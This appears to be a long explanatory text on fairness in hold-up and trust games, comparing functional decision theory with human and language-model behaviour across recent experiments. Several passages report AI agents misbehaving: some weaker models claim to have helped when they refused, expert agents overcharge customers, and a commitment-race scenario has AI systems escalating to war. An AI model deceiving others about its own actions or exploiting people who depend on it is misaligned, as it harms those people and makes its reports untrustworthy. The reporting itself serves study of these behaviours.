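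Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a different rule in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which may be calculated in more than one place. When the driver predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay, she in effect calculates the same function that he will use in the city. An agent who follows functional decision theory chooses the output that would have the best results across all the places where the function is calculated. If the output is "pay", the hitchhiker gets a lift at the cost of the reward, whereas if it is "don't pay", the driver leaves him to die. He therefore pays when he reaches the city, even though he is already safe.

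In the 60/100 game, the right choice under this theory depends on how accurately the investor can predict the proposer. Yudkowsky and Soares gave their driver an accuracy of 99%. With an investor that accurate, a program that offers 80 earns 19.8 kronor on average, while one that offers almost nothing earns about 1. If the investor can only guess, offering 80 earns 10 on average and offering almost nothing earns about 50, so a program following functional decision theory exploits the investor by offering almost nothing. The two offers earn the same when the investor's accuracy is five sixths, the same threshold as for Frank's honest proposers, because the arithmetic is the same.

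Functional decision theory doesn't make a selfish program fair. If the investor would pay when expecting 61 kronor back, the program offers 61 and keeps 39. When the program is the investor, it is still selfish, and it refuses a low offer only if refusing is part of a policy that leads proposers to offer more. If the proposer always offers 10, whoever the investor is, refusing gains nothing, and a program that has somehow already paid accepts the 10.

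### Objections to functional decision theory

Many philosophers think that someone who cares only about money makes a mistake by paying the driver once safely in town. They accept that people who tend to pay get rescued and others don't, but they think this shows only that the situation rewards irrationality. David Lewis made a similar reply in 1981 about Newcomb's problem, another puzzle in which a predictor rewards people for a choice that causes them to lose money.

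In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill described a case designed to show the drawback clearly. You have to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and you can see a bomb in the left-hand box. A predictor who is almost never wrong put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box, because people who would take it even with a bomb inside almost always find no bomb there and save $100. MacAskill considers this absurd when you can already see the bomb.

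An investor could face a milder version. Suppose an investor refuses any offer below 80 kronor, and a proposer misjudges this and offers 79. The investor will never deal with anyone again, and nobody will learn of the outcome. Refusing still costs the investor 79 kronor, and the only reason to do it is that people who would refuse usually get better offers. Defenders of the theory think this reason is enough, because an agent that makes an exception after the mistake is different from one that always refuses, and proposers could have predicted the exception.

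MacAskill also questions whether there is any fact about when two processes calculate the same function. An investor who runs a copy of the proposer's code clearly calculates the same function as the proposer. Another investor may predict repayment from a record showing that programs from the same company nearly always repay. This prediction could be just as accurate, but it isn't obviously a calculation of the proposer's decision. Under functional decision theory, it may then be rational for the proposer to repay the first investor and exploit the second, even though neither investor cares how the prediction was made.

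### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An investor who refuses everything below 80 loses the whole 60 whenever a proposer sincerely believes that 75 is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a less wasteful policy of accepting a deal that is worse for you than the fair one, as long as the other side also gets less than the fair deal would have given them. They then gain nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness.

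His example is a game in which two players each earn 12 if they cooperate fully and 8 if cooperation fails. One player insists on a deal that gives them 14 and the other player 9. Accepting would teach people to insist on such deals, and refusing leaves both with 8. Under his policy, the other player could accept a deal that gives the insisting player 11 and themselves 10. Both would get more than 8, but the insisting player would get 1 less than the fair result of 12.

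In an online discussion, Shlomi turned the idea into a rule. You accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better, on average, by being fair. In the 60/100 game, a proposer who offers the fair amount of 80 keeps 20, and one who offers a lower amount s keeps 100 − s if the investor accepts. The investor should therefore accept s with a probability just under 20/(100 − s).

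| Offer | Proposer keeps if the investor accepts | Chance of acceptance, just under | Investor's average result under the rule | Investor's result from always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | accepts for certain | +20 | +20 |
| 70 | 30 | 67% | −13 | +10 |
| 60 | 40 | 50% | −30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 40% | −40 | −10 |
| 30 | 70 | 29% | −51 | −30 |
| 10 | 90 | 22% | −58 | −50 |

Every offer below 80 earns the proposer slightly less than 20 on average, so a selfish proposer who knows the rule offers 80. The chance of acceptance falls as the offer gets worse, but never below 20%, because the punishment only needs to be enough to remove the proposer's profit. By contrast, people in Stockholm refused no offer above 10 kronor when there were no messages, while under the rule they would have refused more than half of the offers of around 50.

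The last two columns show what the rule costs. At an offer of 70, an investor who accepts makes a profit of 10, and an investor who follows the rule loses 13 on average. The rule pays only if it changes the offer, so the proposer has to know about it and believe the investor will follow it. A causal decision theorist who wants only money wouldn't follow it, because once the offer arrives, accepting always earns more. It is also hard to verify that an investor follows the rule, since a single acceptance looks the same whether the investor accepts half the time or always.

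Yudkowsky notes that a proposer who makes an unfair offer must end up worse off even after counting what they could get elsewhere. If a refused proposer could make the same offer of 10 to one investor after another without losing anything, someone would eventually accept, and the proposer would still get 90. The rule works better for relationship-specific investments, where the proposer has only one investor to deal with.

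### When ideas of fairness clash

Yudkowsky assumed that each side already has a fair division in mind and asked how to act on it, but he did not say how to find one. In the 60/100 game, the equal net split of 80 and the equal split of 50 are both reasonable candidates, and the rule doesn't help an investor who thinks 80 is fair deal with a proposer who thinks 50 is. The proposer offers 50, and the investor accepts 40% of the time and loses 40 kronor on average, so an investor who expects this doesn't invest.

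One reader proposed that each player should receive the amount the other considers fair for them. If the investor thinks the proposer deserves 20 kronor, and the proposer thinks the investor deserves 70, they get those amounts and throw away the remaining 10. The investor still gains 10, so investing is worthwhile. But if the proposer thinks the investor deserves only 50, the investor loses 10, and the players throw away 30.

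Another reader pointed out a weakness in this arrangement. The proposer receives 20 no matter how much they name for the investor, so they have no reason to name 70 instead of 50. Even a slight taste for seeing the other player do badly would lead them to name 50. Under Yudkowsky's version, a less fair proposal always lowers the proposer's own payoff at least a little. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, gives a formal treatment for any number of players, each of whom has a set of outcomes they don't regard as exploitation.

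A player can also gain by settling on a standard before the other side does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how their options came about. They give in to anyone who has already made a firm commitment, and commit themselves against anyone who will give in. If the investor first commits to refusing anything under 99, a proposer of this kind offers 99. If the proposer first commits to offering 61 and no more, an investor of this kind invests and accepts 61. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done.

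Who moves first in this sense depends on which agent learns about the other's commitment before making its own, not necessarily on who acts earlier. The problem worries people who think about advanced AI because two programs might predict or inspect each other long before they meet. Each has a reason to stop thinking and commit, even though more thought would lead to better commitments.

If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, they can make a loss unavoidable. Suppose the investor has committed to refusing anything under 80 and the proposer to offering no more than 70. If they find out before the investment, the investor stays out and they forgo the net surplus of 40. If they find out afterwards, the investor also loses the 60 invested. Kokotajlo gives a more extreme example, in which two AI systems both resolve to punish bullying severely but define it slightly differently,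 and end up at war.

People face some of the same incentives, but they can rarely bind themselves completely and usually have a reputation to consider. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might find commitment easier because they could change their own code, though he is not certain the problem is a big one. The question is unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, first argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw four days later, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

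### Why human generosity is not evidence for another decision theory

People often repay investors and sometimes refuse low offers, but the experiments don't support the conclusion that they reason as functional decision theory recommends. A proposer who dislikes being far ahead, or who would feel guilty about breaking a promise, prefers offering 80 to offering 10. An angry investor would rather lose 10 kronor than let the proposer keep 90. Both care about more than money, and both choose the act whose consequences they like best, as causal decision theory recommends.

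In most of these experiments, functional decision theory would also give a purely selfish person little reason to be generous. An investor who is paired with an anonymous proposer and receives no message can't respond to that proposer's disposition. Under either theory, a selfish proposer who understood this would offer as little as the investor was likely to accept.

A defender could reply that investors have some idea of how people in general think, and that a proposer's reasoning resembles other people's. The resemblance would have to be very strong to matter, because a proposer earns 20 by offering 80 and almost 100 by offering almost nothing. The generous policy therefore earns more on average only if it makes investment about five times as likely.

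To tell the theories apart, an experimenter would have to vary how well investors can predict a proposer's choice, while keeping the payoffs, the investor's stated expectations and any promises the same. A proposer who cares about fairness or guilt should then behave the same way throughout, while one who cares only about money and follows functional decision theory should repay investors who predict accurately and exploit the rest.

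## How language models play these games

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. Developers increasingly deploy these models as agents that make decisions for a person or a firm. Programmers do not write explicit rules for whether such an agent repays an investor or refuses a low offer, so experimenters have to find out by having it play the game, as they do with people.

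### Two recent models and five sets of rules

In a preprint from October 2026, Yao and colleagues gave Hoppe and Schmitz's contract game to two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They kept the original amounts but put them in thousands of dollars, so adapting the unit cost the seller $8,000 and raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The models played under the same four sets of rules: no contract, a fixed price of $15,000, a binding option to buy at $15,000, and a renegotiable option. A fifth version had no contract but mentioned $15,000 as a commonly quoted, nonbinding price.

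The researchers told each agent which firm it worked for, instructed it to maximise that firm's profit and gave it the full rules. They wrote 96 business scenarios, such as adapting a water-treatment unit to one aquarium's tanks. They used two wordings, and in half the scenarios they tripled all the amounts. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to another copy of itself, for a total of 1,440 games. Each pair met once and exchanged no messages.

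Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option. No seller adapted in the 864 games that had a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign. Backward induction predicts these outcomes. The renegotiable option had raised investment among people from 41.5% to 67.2%, but it made no difference to the agents' investment. One seller who had signed it expected the buyer to decline the option and offer about 0 in any case, and concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

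Without a binding option, the agents gave up some or all of the 14 they could have shared. They did better than people only with the binding option, where about one human pair in eleven failed to invest.

Neither mentioning 15 nor signing a renegotiable option affected the agents, so these games can't show which of the two matters to people.

The 1,440 games are also weaker evidence than 1,440 independent results would be. Investment was the same in every scenario, with both wordings and both sets of amounts, so the games are in effect repeated measurements of two models. They show that the result doesn't depend on the business setting, but not that other models would play the same way.

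### What a buyer would have paid

No seller adapted the unit without a binding option, so the games don't show how a buyer would have treated a seller who did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller either had or had not adapted the unit, and asked what they would offer. Every buyer offered 0 or 1, even when the unit was adapted and worth 22, or 66 with the amounts tripled. None used the renegotiable option to pay the agreed price.

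On average, adapting would have brought the seller almost no extra revenue and cost 8, for a net loss of 7.8 to 8.0. Sellers in the main games had foreseen this. They expected adapting to bring in an extra 15 under the binding option, but no more than 0.29, on average, under the other rules that left the price to the buyer. By contrast, the Stockholm proposers offered almost half of the total on average.

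The researchers did not test how a seller responds to an offer of 1 after paying for the adaptation. Sellers did accept offers of 0 and 1 for unadapted units, but they had lost nothing and had not been exploited. The preprint therefore doesn't show whether these agents would ever retaliate, although the buyers clearly didn't expect them to.

### Without the instruction to maximise profit

An agent told to maximise profit may simply be following instructions, so Yao and colleagues ran a further 1,152 games to compare the original instructions with a version that left out the sentence about profit. They also stopped asking sellers to forecast their revenue before deciding, since that request might itself have led sellers to calculate. Sellers still adapted in every game with the binding option, and never adapted when there was no contract or the option was renegotiable. In the separate test,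 buyers still offered no more than 1 for an adapted unit.

This makes it unlikely that one sentence produced the result, but it is a weak test of what the models would do without a goal. The instructions still cast each model as a firm's sales or procurement agent, and a person in that job would normally try to earn money for the firm. One of the two wordings also still described the payoffs as profit. The human participants, by contrast, played for themselves and could be generous with their own money. A closer comparison would tell the model that it is a participant in an experiment and may keep whatever it earns.

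### Recall or reasoning

The hold-up problem appears in many textbooks, and the textbook answer also earns the most in the original game. Yao and colleagues therefore ran 384 more games with different numbers to find out whether the agents were following the payoffs or repeating what they had read.

With the original numbers, a seller could get the binding option right by checking only that the price of 15 is above the cost of adapting, or only that it is above the unadapted unit's value to the buyer. The new numbers make one or the other shortcut fail.

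In one scenario, the unit was worth 14 to the buyer unadapted and 42 adapted, and the option price was 10. The buyer would gain by paying 10 in either case, so the seller was sure of a sale and would waste money by adapting. None of the 48 sellers who faced numbers like these adapted, although the price would have covered the cost.

In another scenario, adapting cost 30 and the option price was 21. The buyer would pay 21 only for an adapted unit, so adapting would secure the sale but lose the seller 9. No seller adapted in such cases either, but only nine games reached that decision. Opus was the seller in all nine, because Sol never signed such a contract as a seller. When the option price made adapting worthwhile, sellers adapted in all 96 games.

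So the agents weren't just applying a remembered rule that options protect investments. Remembering is harder to rule out when the option can be renegotiated, because no option price then makes investing worthwhile. An agent that works out the answer would make the same choice as one that remembers it.

### When the investor names the price

The researchers also reversed the bargaining power. A buyer agent chose how much to invest, from level 0 to 3, and dealt with a pricing program that maximised the seller's revenue. In one version the program set the price after seeing the investment, and in the other the agent set it.

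In one scenario, a film studio could prepare its building for a supplier's motion-capture system:

| Level | Value of the system to the studio | Cost of preparation | Studio's gain if it names the price | Studio's gain if the program names the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 79.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | 129.5 | −14.5 |
| 2 | 167.5 | 30 | 137 | −29.5 |
| 3 | 172.5 | 45 | 127 | −44.5 |

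The program accepts any price of 0.5 or more, and when it names the price, it leaves the studio only 0.5. The studio should therefore choose level 2 when it names the price and level 0 when the program does. Opus and Sol made the most profitable choice in all 768 of their decisions and never paid more than 0.5 when they named the price.

Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did much worse when they had the bargaining power. The best possible result averaged 137, and Luna fell short of it by 88.9 and Haiku by 31.8. Most of Luna's shortfall came from offering the program far more than the minimum it would have accepted. When the instructions stated what the program would accept, Haiku stopped overpaying and Luna's overpayment fell by about half, so much of the apparent generosity was a failure to predict the program's response.

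### What the comparison with people leaves out

Yao and colleagues took the human investment rates from Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory, where the participants, incentives and procedures were different. The main results come from only two models, and Opus never played against Opus. The games also left out much of what protects investors in human experiments, such as promises and reputation.

A few other studies of contracts between models point in a similar direction. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirshner and co-authors (2025) in which one party hires another whose effort it can't enforce directly. Human employers often offered a bonus and relied on trust, while language models in the same position chose enforceable incentive contracts. Models built for step-by-step reasoning chose them even more often. Zhang and Xu (2026) have begun to apply the theory of incomplete contracts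 to investment incentives when people delegate to AI agents.

Yao and colleagues recommend that firms that let agents trade with each other use an option contract that rules out renegotiation and sets a price at which the buyer wants only the adapted unit. But as with people, something outside the contract has to stop the two sides from renegotiating anyway.

### Models that give most of the money away

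Not every model plays like this. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models in ordinary ultimatum games with $10 to $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The table shows the average share each model offered as proposer and the lowest share it said a responder should accept.

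| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled version (32 billion) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

People usually offer 40–50%, so two of the six models were more generous than people and three were less generous. If the two most generous models offered the same shares in the 60/100 game, investing would be profitable on average, unlike with the Stockholm proposers in the silent game.

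Offers varied widely around these averages. With $10 at stake, the larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. Yet according to its own answers, an AI responder facing another AI should accept about 2% of $10. Four of the six models offered less as the amount grew, and four offered more when the responder was a person.

The generous models' explanations often described refusal as the main risk. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and offer $9 to make acceptance more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be polite and helpful has made them too eager to please, but they did not compare models with and without that training. They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

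All six models appear to give up a large share of what they could have earned as proposers. The figures depend on the lowest offer the other player would accept, which Araujo and Uhlig had to assume. They used 25% for people and, for AI responders, the same model's average stated minimum. On that basis, the larger Llama model gave up 96% of its possible earnings when it played for itself against another AI. GPT-5 mini did equally badly when it advised a person facing an AI, but for the opposite reason. It offered very little, and most of its offers must have fallen just short of a minimum close to zero, so a large loss in this study is not always a sign of generosity.

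### Model generation, reasoning and instructions

The results vary so much partly because the studies used models of different ages. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with people, most of which used older models. In bargaining and cooperation games, the models were usually fairer or more cooperative than people. GPT-3.5, for example, cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In an ultimatum experiment from 2024, agents came closer to the prediction for self-interested players as their reasoning improved. Teo took many findings from abstracts and could seldom extract the size of a difference, so the review is a guide only to the direction of the differences.

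*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving three models the same instructions, of the kind that human participants receive. In a trust game with yes-or-no choices, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invested 97% of the time and repaid 95% of the time. People in an earlier experiment invested 44% of the time and repaid 33% of the time. Unlike people, GPT-4o hardly responded to changes in the amounts at stake. It also predicted that only 64% of partners would repay, a much lower rate than its own.

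Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, received the same instructions and almost never cooperated, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game, as a self-interested player would. The earlier finding that language models are kinder than people in trust games therefore applies only to one generation of chat models.

However, reasoning cannot be the only cause, because Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models failed to cooperate in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned before answering. Newer models' training methods probably matter too, but none of these studies isolates their effect.

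Changing the instructions has less predictable effects. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was either purely self-interested or morally motivated. Both versions kept cooperating at high rates and did not adjust to the payoffs as the descriptions implied they would. But in the Chicago study, telling the larger Llama model that it was advising a person cut its offers by more than two thirds.

Teo proposes an explanation for the gap between models and people. People fall short of the textbook solution because they can't do all the necessary reasoning, whereas the solution is already in a model's training data and the model only needs to reproduce it. This would explain how Opus and Sol played the contract games with the original numbers. It fits less well with the games in which Yao and colleagues changed the numbers, and it doesn't explain GPT-4o or the Llama models at all. Those models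 offered several times the textbook amount in the ultimatum game, even though its solution is as easy to find in print as any in game theory.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on new examples, whereas instructions leave it unchanged. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to have two different dispositions, using just 400 examples for each. All the examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding.

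The selfish version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if neither does, while a player who cooperates alone gets 34 and the other gets 90. A selfish second player never cooperates, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The first player's choice depends on how it expects the second player to respond. The examples assumed that 28% of people repay cooperation and 11% cooperate even after the first player has not. Cooperating then yields 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 on average, and not cooperating yields 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7. A selfish first player should therefore cooperate, just as a selfish investor should invest when it expects enough partners to repay.

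The moral version gave half its weight to its own expected payoff and half to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. If everyone cooperated first but exploited anyone who cooperated with them, each player would get 34 half the time and 90 half the time, an average of 62. If everyone repaid cooperation, each would get 81. That difference of 19 outweighs the extra 9 from exploiting a particular partner, so the moral version repays cooperation.

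The researchers then tested both versions in the trust and ultimatum games, which had not been part of the training:

| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: repays | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
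| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The selfish version played exactly as trained in the game it had trained on, but in the trust game it repaid more than half of the investors, which a selfish player would never do. In the most unequal ultimatum game, a responder received 15 points by accepting and 10 by refusing. The selfish version refused every time and the moral version almost every time, while 81% of people accepted. Neither rule explains these refusals, because a selfish player would choose 15 points over 10 and, as Lu and colleagues note, a player with the moral preferences would accept any offer.

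So training for one disposition had produced another that nobody intended. Lu and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistencies to the small, narrow set of examples, and a larger set might remove them. For now, a fine-tuned model's behavior in a prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of how it would treat an investor.

### Telling the seller to be fair

Instructions about fairness worked better in a market that Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Four experts competed for four customers, each of whom had a small or large problem that only the experts could diagnose. A small treatment cost the expert 2 and a large one cost 6, and solving the problem was worth 10 to the customer. A customer who chose an expert had to accept whatever treatment and price followed. Like an investor, the customer took a risk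 first and then depended on the other side's restraint.

In the version without regulation, experts could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In a single round, experts given no goal always intended to do this, as did those told to maximise their own payoff. One sentence telling the expert to care only about fairness towards the customer almost eliminated the cheating, though some unnecessary treatment remained. Telling the expert to maximise the two players' combined payoff had a similar effect.

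But honest experts did not necessarily attract customers. In the single-round market without regulation, no customer chose a fair-minded expert, because the prices put them off. Customers did choose the experts told to care about the combined payoff, but those experts charged so little that they lost money. Customers could not see an expert's instructions, so the fair-minded experts gained nothing from their honesty.

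When the market ran for 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and customers soon took part. Self-interested experts kept cheating, and customers kept returning to them. Letting customers recognise individual experts raised the group's total earnings from about $15 to about $20 a round when experts had no stated goal, but lowered them from about $15 to less than $10 when experts were self-interested. In human versions of this market, fewer customers take part, but reputation has more consistent benefits.

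### Gossip between agents

Reputation seems to work better between models when news about a player reaches everyone. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which one agent can take a loss to give another a larger benefit. The two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. But roles alternate, and a helper may receive help from someone else in the next round.

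In theory, helping can be worthwhile if others learn about it. If agents help only those who have always helped, an agent that helps now can expect to be helped a round later. Helping is then worthwhile if that later benefit, discounted for the delay, is at least as large as what the agent gives up by helping. If agents know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

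The researchers told all the agents to pursue their own interests. In the open-ended game without gossip, the four models that the researchers classed as reasoning models never helped. Two of the four chat models never helped either, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. The researchers then let each recipient comment publicly on the other agent's behavior, in one of five tones that included praise and criticism. With these comments, the reasoning models helped 69% to 100% of the time, and the chat models helped 60% to 99% of the time.

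In games with a known end, most reasoning models refused to help despite the gossip, as the theory predicts, but some chat models helped anyway. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no less cooperative by nature, but are more sensitive to whether cooperation will be rewarded. This sensitivity may also explain why reputation had so little effect in Erlei and Meub's market, where each customer knew only about their own dealings with an expert and everyone knew that the market would close after 16 rounds.

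Gossip can also be false. When two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread lies about the other agents, most models still earned more than the liars because they checked the gossip against their own experience. In another version, agents could report on their own behaviour. The stronger reasoning models mostly helped and told the truth, while some weaker models refused to help but claimed to have helped. These reports resemble promises in that lying could bring a short-term advantage. But they describe past actions, so they don't show whether an agent would keep a promise about a future division.

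### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting six models to cooperate, including repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. One of their four games was a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything instead, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets 0. The investor gets 4 by not investing, which is better than investing if they expect the partner to keep everything.

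A contract in this experiment is an agreed payment that depends on what the players do. For example, the partner might agree to pay the investor 11 if the partner keeps everything. Keeping everything would then leave the partner with 9 instead of 20, so the partner would earn more by sharing, and the investor could safely invest.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, under rules that everyone knows. It could invest and share if both players delegate, and refuse to cooperate if only one does. Each player would then do worse by not delegating when the other delegates.

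Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism they tested can, in principle, support cooperation between self-interested players. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best between capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when the agents' partners changed. The mechanisms worked even better when the researchers simulated a population in which the more profitable models became more common. Without any mechanism, such selection normally favours players who exploit others.

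The success of contracts is consistent with the results for the binding option in Yao and colleagues' experiment, but such contracts don't solve the usual hold-up problem. In the trust game, the experimenter's computer records what each player does and enforces the payment, whereas in a hold-up problem the investment can't be verified. A mediator has the same difficulty if it can't observe the investment.

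### People who deal with AI agents

People also change their behaviour when they know the other player is a machine. Teo lists an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) in which people played a guessing game. The player whose number is closest to a set fraction of the average wins, so players should choose lower numbers the more steps of reasoning they expect of each other. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, which suggests they expected the models to reason further. An investor who expected the same of an AI proposer would have good reason not to invest.

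Erlei and Meub describe an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which participants wrote instructions for a language model that bargained for them. The participants' personalities still affected the results through these instructions, and fair splits remained common.

An earlier experiment by Erlei (2025) let human experts hand their decisions to a language model. If customers could see the model's goal, experts who cared about their customers could use the model to attract business away from selfish experts. Customers trusted the model less than they trusted a human expert when its goal was hidden.
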